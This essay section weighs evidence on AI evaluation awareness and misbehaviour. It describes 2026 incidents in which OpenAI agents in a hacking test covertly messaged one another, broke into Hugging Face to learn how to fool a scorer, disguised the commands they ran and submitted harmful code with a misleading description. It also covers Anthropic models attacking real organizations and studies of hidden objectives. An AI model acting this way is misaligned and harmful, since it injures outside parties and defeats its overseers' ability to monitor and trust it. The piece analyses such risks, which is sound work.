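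Summerfield and colleagues think the term "evaluation awareness" claims too much. In one study, researchers showed models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test, and the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They are right about that study, but a test can mislead if a model's behavior changes with the signs of a test, even if the model isn't aware of being tested in any rich sense. Volkswagen's software produced false readings without understanding anything about regulators. The experiments with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that their behavior does change with the signs of a test.

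### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents can use tools and work on their own for long periods. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test that required them to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden flag. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

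METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task.

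On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. But METR found that many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not give them the flag. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags anyway. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

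These agents knew they were in a test, and this helped cause the attack because they were trying to satisfy an examiner that didn't exist. Research on evaluation awareness has focused on models that look safer in tests than they really are, but a test can also provoke harm that ordinary use would not.

The agents did try to hide what they were doing. In about 7 percent of the records METR examined, they had made it look as if they had run a different command, though every case METR found was a small trial. This concealment was aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst cases, an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description.

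This account of motives relies heavily on what the agents wrote as they worked, which may not reflect what caused their actions. In an earlier experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models often changed their answers after receiving a hint, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20 to 30 percent of the time. METR had no access to the main model, and it had to use other AI agents to read the enormous records. Most of those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. The agreement with OpenAI also left out the questions that matter most for propensity: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

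Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained about these limits and about OpenAI's right to remove non-public information from the report. One pointed out that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's targets may be impossible to attack in the intended way, and argued that the test itself was an important cause of the behavior. An agent told to hack, with no legitimate way to succeed, is in an unusual position, so its behavior is weak evidence of how often a model would attack somebody while doing office work.

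The attack is nevertheless a counterexample to the claim that only contrived experiments produce dangerous behavior. The test was artificial, but nobody designed it to tempt agents into attacking a real company. The attack also closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a robot that steals paperclips. The agents pursued a goal people had given them by means nobody had authorized, and OpenAI then deactivated the main model. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected owners to discover such behavior before it did serious damage, and here the damage occurred during the early test.

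The episode also shows that an absence of reports can be weak evidence that dangerous behavior isn't happening. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that METR cites. In June, there was still no public evidence that AI agents were secretly organizing themselves, even though they already were.

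On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. This shows that the models could do real damage when a boundary failed. It is weaker evidence of a tendency to break rules, because a model instructed to attack a practice target may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. To judge the model's intent, an investigator would have to know whether it realized the target was real and carried on.

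The UK AI Security Institute counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, which stories about single incidents leave out. Of its 122 runs, 10 (about 8 percent) contained unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. The 19 actions are not independent pieces of evidence, since a run that has gone wrong once may easily do so again. The count also does not show why the models acted as they did, or how often they would do so in ordinary use.

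The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate what caused the worst ones. These logs would be most useful if they also recorded how much the agents were used, because dozens of incidents in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than dozens in a billion.

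### Which absences should reduce the worry?

A skeptic can fairly complain that the worry about dangerous AI behavior seems impossible to refute, because people who hold it count misbehavior as evidence and say that a model that behaves well may be hiding something. A hypothesis that fits every observation equally well gains no support from any of them.

By the risk principle that Strevens describes, anyone who counts the attack on Hugging Face as evidence for the worry must count a July without such an attack as evidence against it, though perhaps much weaker evidence. Good behavior must therefore count as some evidence against danger, and even in the example with the patient hostile system, clean tests lowered the probability of danger from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

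To lower the estimated risk further, researchers need tests that a dangerous system would probably fail. They can replay real work so that a model finds no signs of a test, or give it what looks like an unwatched opportunity to break a rule. If the model behaves well, and researchers have checked that it couldn't tell it was being tested, the result is also evidence against bad behavior that a model would hide when it thought it was being watched.

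They can also look inside the model and measure how well their methods work by hiding something for other people to find. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data. If an audit caught nine in ten dangerous systems and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the remaining 2.2 percent in the example to about 0.2 percent. A weakness of such tests is that a system deliberately built to hide a goal may be easier to catch than one that develops a goal by accident.

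The treacherous turn hypothesis also makes the testable prediction that weaker models should sometimes hide things badly, since a system is unlikely to become perfect at concealment in one step. If models kept getting better at planning and worked for years under close monitoring without ever making clumsy attempts to deceive people, the hypothesis would become much less plausible. For now, this test gives skeptics only limited support because researchers have seen such attempts, though many of them occurred in the kind of contrived experiment that Summerfield and colleagues criticize.

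The absence of dangerous behavior should hardly reduce concern when the system couldn't have carried it out or nobody would have noticed. A chatbot without tools can't break into a company, so its clean record is almost no evidence about an agent with tools. The same applies to a model too weak to carry out the act, and to real use that nobody monitors. Someone who cites the lack of incidents should be able to explain how an incident would have been detected.

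People who worry about AI also need evidence for their claims. The attack in July refuted the claim that AI agents never do such things outside staged experiments, but it doesn't make every other feared behavior likely. Similarly, Tiffereau's recipe for gold was no more likely to work after Rutherford showed that elements can change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has a good set of past cases from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and refuting one claim doesn't provide one. Someone who fears that AI systems will try to seize power needs evidence that they form lasting goals and hide them from people. The July agents were persistent and tried to conceal their cheating, but METR found little sign that they had any goal beyond a passing score.
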